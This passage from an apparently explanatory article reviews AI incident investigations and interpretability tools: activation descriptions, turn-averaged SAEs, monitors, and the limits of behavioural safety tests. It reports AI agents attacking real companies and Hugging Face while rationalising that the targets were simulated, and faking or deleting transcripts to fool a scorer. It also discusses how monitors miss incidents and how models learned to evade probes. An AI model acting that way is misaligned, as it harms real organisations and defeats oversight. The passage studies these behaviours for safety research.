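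The investigators also applied NLAs to the model's answers to their questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless, the NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and would probably have carried on with the task.

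For another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the investigators tried to rule out a spurious signal. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets and then carried on with its task, but no reliable sign in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because an answer that agrees to stop contains no argument for continuing. It would be more informative to compare the 10 answers with equally argumentative ones from a model that really was in a simulation.

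Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that its statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. An untrained reader might well form a stronger impression, because the phrase "Building a justification for continuing" reads like a confession, and readers need some knowledge of NLAs to see why it might not be one.

In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. They could answer the main question without looking inside the model.

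Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

### The OpenAI incident, from transcripts alone

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either.

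The investigators had good reason to want evidence besides the transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful small-scale fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Agents can't edit their past activations in the same way.

But nobody could compute those activations afterward. METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't query it either. Recording every activation isn't practical, so Henry suggests running probes for a few chosen concepts while the model works. Henry also cites research in which models learned to evade such probes completely, though only with access to the probe or control over the training.

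It's not clear that white-box evidence would have changed METR's conclusions. Investigators at Anthropic had both the models and the tools, and still learned more from rerunning the transcripts. At OpenAI, the most obvious gap was not interpretability but a monitor of written reasoning that existed and wasn't running. The company says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

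### Features for a whole turn

Long transcripts are a problem for any method that analyzes one token at a time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If an SAE has 50 active units per token, a response of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 activations to interpret, and many of them concern grammar or particular words.

*Turn-averaged SAEs*, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced in June, reduce this to one short list per turn. Researchers average the model's activations over all *n* tokens in a single message from the user or the assistant:

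$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{x}_t$$

They then train an SAE to reconstruct the average. With 50 active units per input, a 1,000-token response would have 50 unit activations instead of 50,000.

In one example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest units in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE was a unit for wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

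The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare turn-averaged and ordinary SAE units on a set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged units as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to use the units to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged units and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contained specific words from the text. The turn-averaged units also worked on turns 150 times longer than the average training turn.

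These results are preliminary, and a language model's preference for a description doesn't show that the description is correct. Averaging also weakens brief signals, as it does when an NLA describes averaged activations. If a feature is active at only one token in 1,000, averaging shrinks it to a thousandth of its original size, so the signal from a single false line in a long script could easily disappear.

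Turn-averaged units are also less suitable for explaining a computation. The model doesn't compute the average at any layer, so a unit that describes the average doesn't correspond to a step in producing the answer. An auditor could use these units to find turns worth reading, but would have to examine individual tokens to find out what caused the behaviour.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

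Lindsey cites these investigations as one reason the interpretability team moved towards nearer-term safety work over the year before the December 2026 announcement. Investigators repeatedly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to a decision.

Another reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey cites the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve more without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress on the tools also influenced the decision. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be tractable.

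Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on these translation tools. According to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A mediocre monitor can still be useful as a backup if it catches incidents the main monitor misses. Suppose a text monitor misses 10% of serious incidents and an activation monitor misses half. If their mistakes are independent, only 5% of incidents will get past both, but if the activation monitor misses every incident the text monitor misses, adding it won't catch any more.

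Anthropic found that its new monitors for sabotage and recklessness, which read the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation led them to treat it as posing no real risk. An activation monitor might have caught the signs in the NLA descriptions that the situation was real, but those signs appeared at only a fifth of the relevant actions. Some simpler defences would have worked, since Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour and the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

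### Safety claims that behaviour can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators are relying on behavioural tests to show that a model has no hidden objective, which these tests can't do. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it will produce the same results as a model with no such objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for other claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently.

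Suppose a harmless model always passes a test, and a model with a hidden objective passes with probability *q*. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden objective by *q*. If *q* is 1, as in Seth and Sankarapu's case, the test provides no information. If *q* is 0.2, a pass cuts the odds to a fifth of what they were. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, as long as models that have one sometimes fail. But nobody knows *q* for a capable model, and *q* probably rises as models get better at recognising tests.

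Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They estimated what access to a model someone would need to check the claims in each, and compared it with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They call the difference the *audit gap*. All seven documents they examined most closely had one. They acknowledge that some of these judgements are debatable, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

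Their solution is a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a safety claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects when the claim applies, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on new data;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model and shows that the safe behaviour depends on them;
- a comparison showing that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during safety training.

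Seth and Sankarapu ask for three kinds of evidence because any one alone could mislead. An independent evaluator would reproduce the results on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They think probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full versions of that experiment on the largest models are not yet feasible, and neither is the comparison of models before and after safety training, which requires access to the base model.

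The audits of Claude support parts of this argument. Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record on its 100 scenarios, and steering showed that the record depended partly on the model treating the scenarios as possible tests. The auditors used white-box access to lower *q* in the calculation above, which made their behavioural test more informative, but they still relied on that test.

The Mythos 5 incident is weaker evidence for the argument than it might seem. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem, but the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. A better behavioural test could therefore have revealed the problem before release, even though the investigators are still unsure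 what the model believed.

None of these audits established that something was absent. The investigators of the language switching, the calculator and the false variable all started from behaviour someone had already noticed and used the model's internals to look for its cause. That is much easier than showing that a model has no hidden objective.

The pilot doesn't close this gap either. Seth and Sankarapu require each claim to have the form "the model reliably does this in that context", with an outcome the evaluator can check, such as refusing to help make a biological weapon. "The model has no hidden objective" doesn't seem to fit that form, although claims like it motivate their proposal. They accept that if internal evidence can't be made reproducible enough, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

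Their case for the value of white-box tools also draws on the auditing game about reward-model biases, in which the successful teams relied heavily on the training data. The most convincing evidence about the Russian replies also came from training data. The pilot would let an outside evaluator run code on a model's activations but not see its training data.
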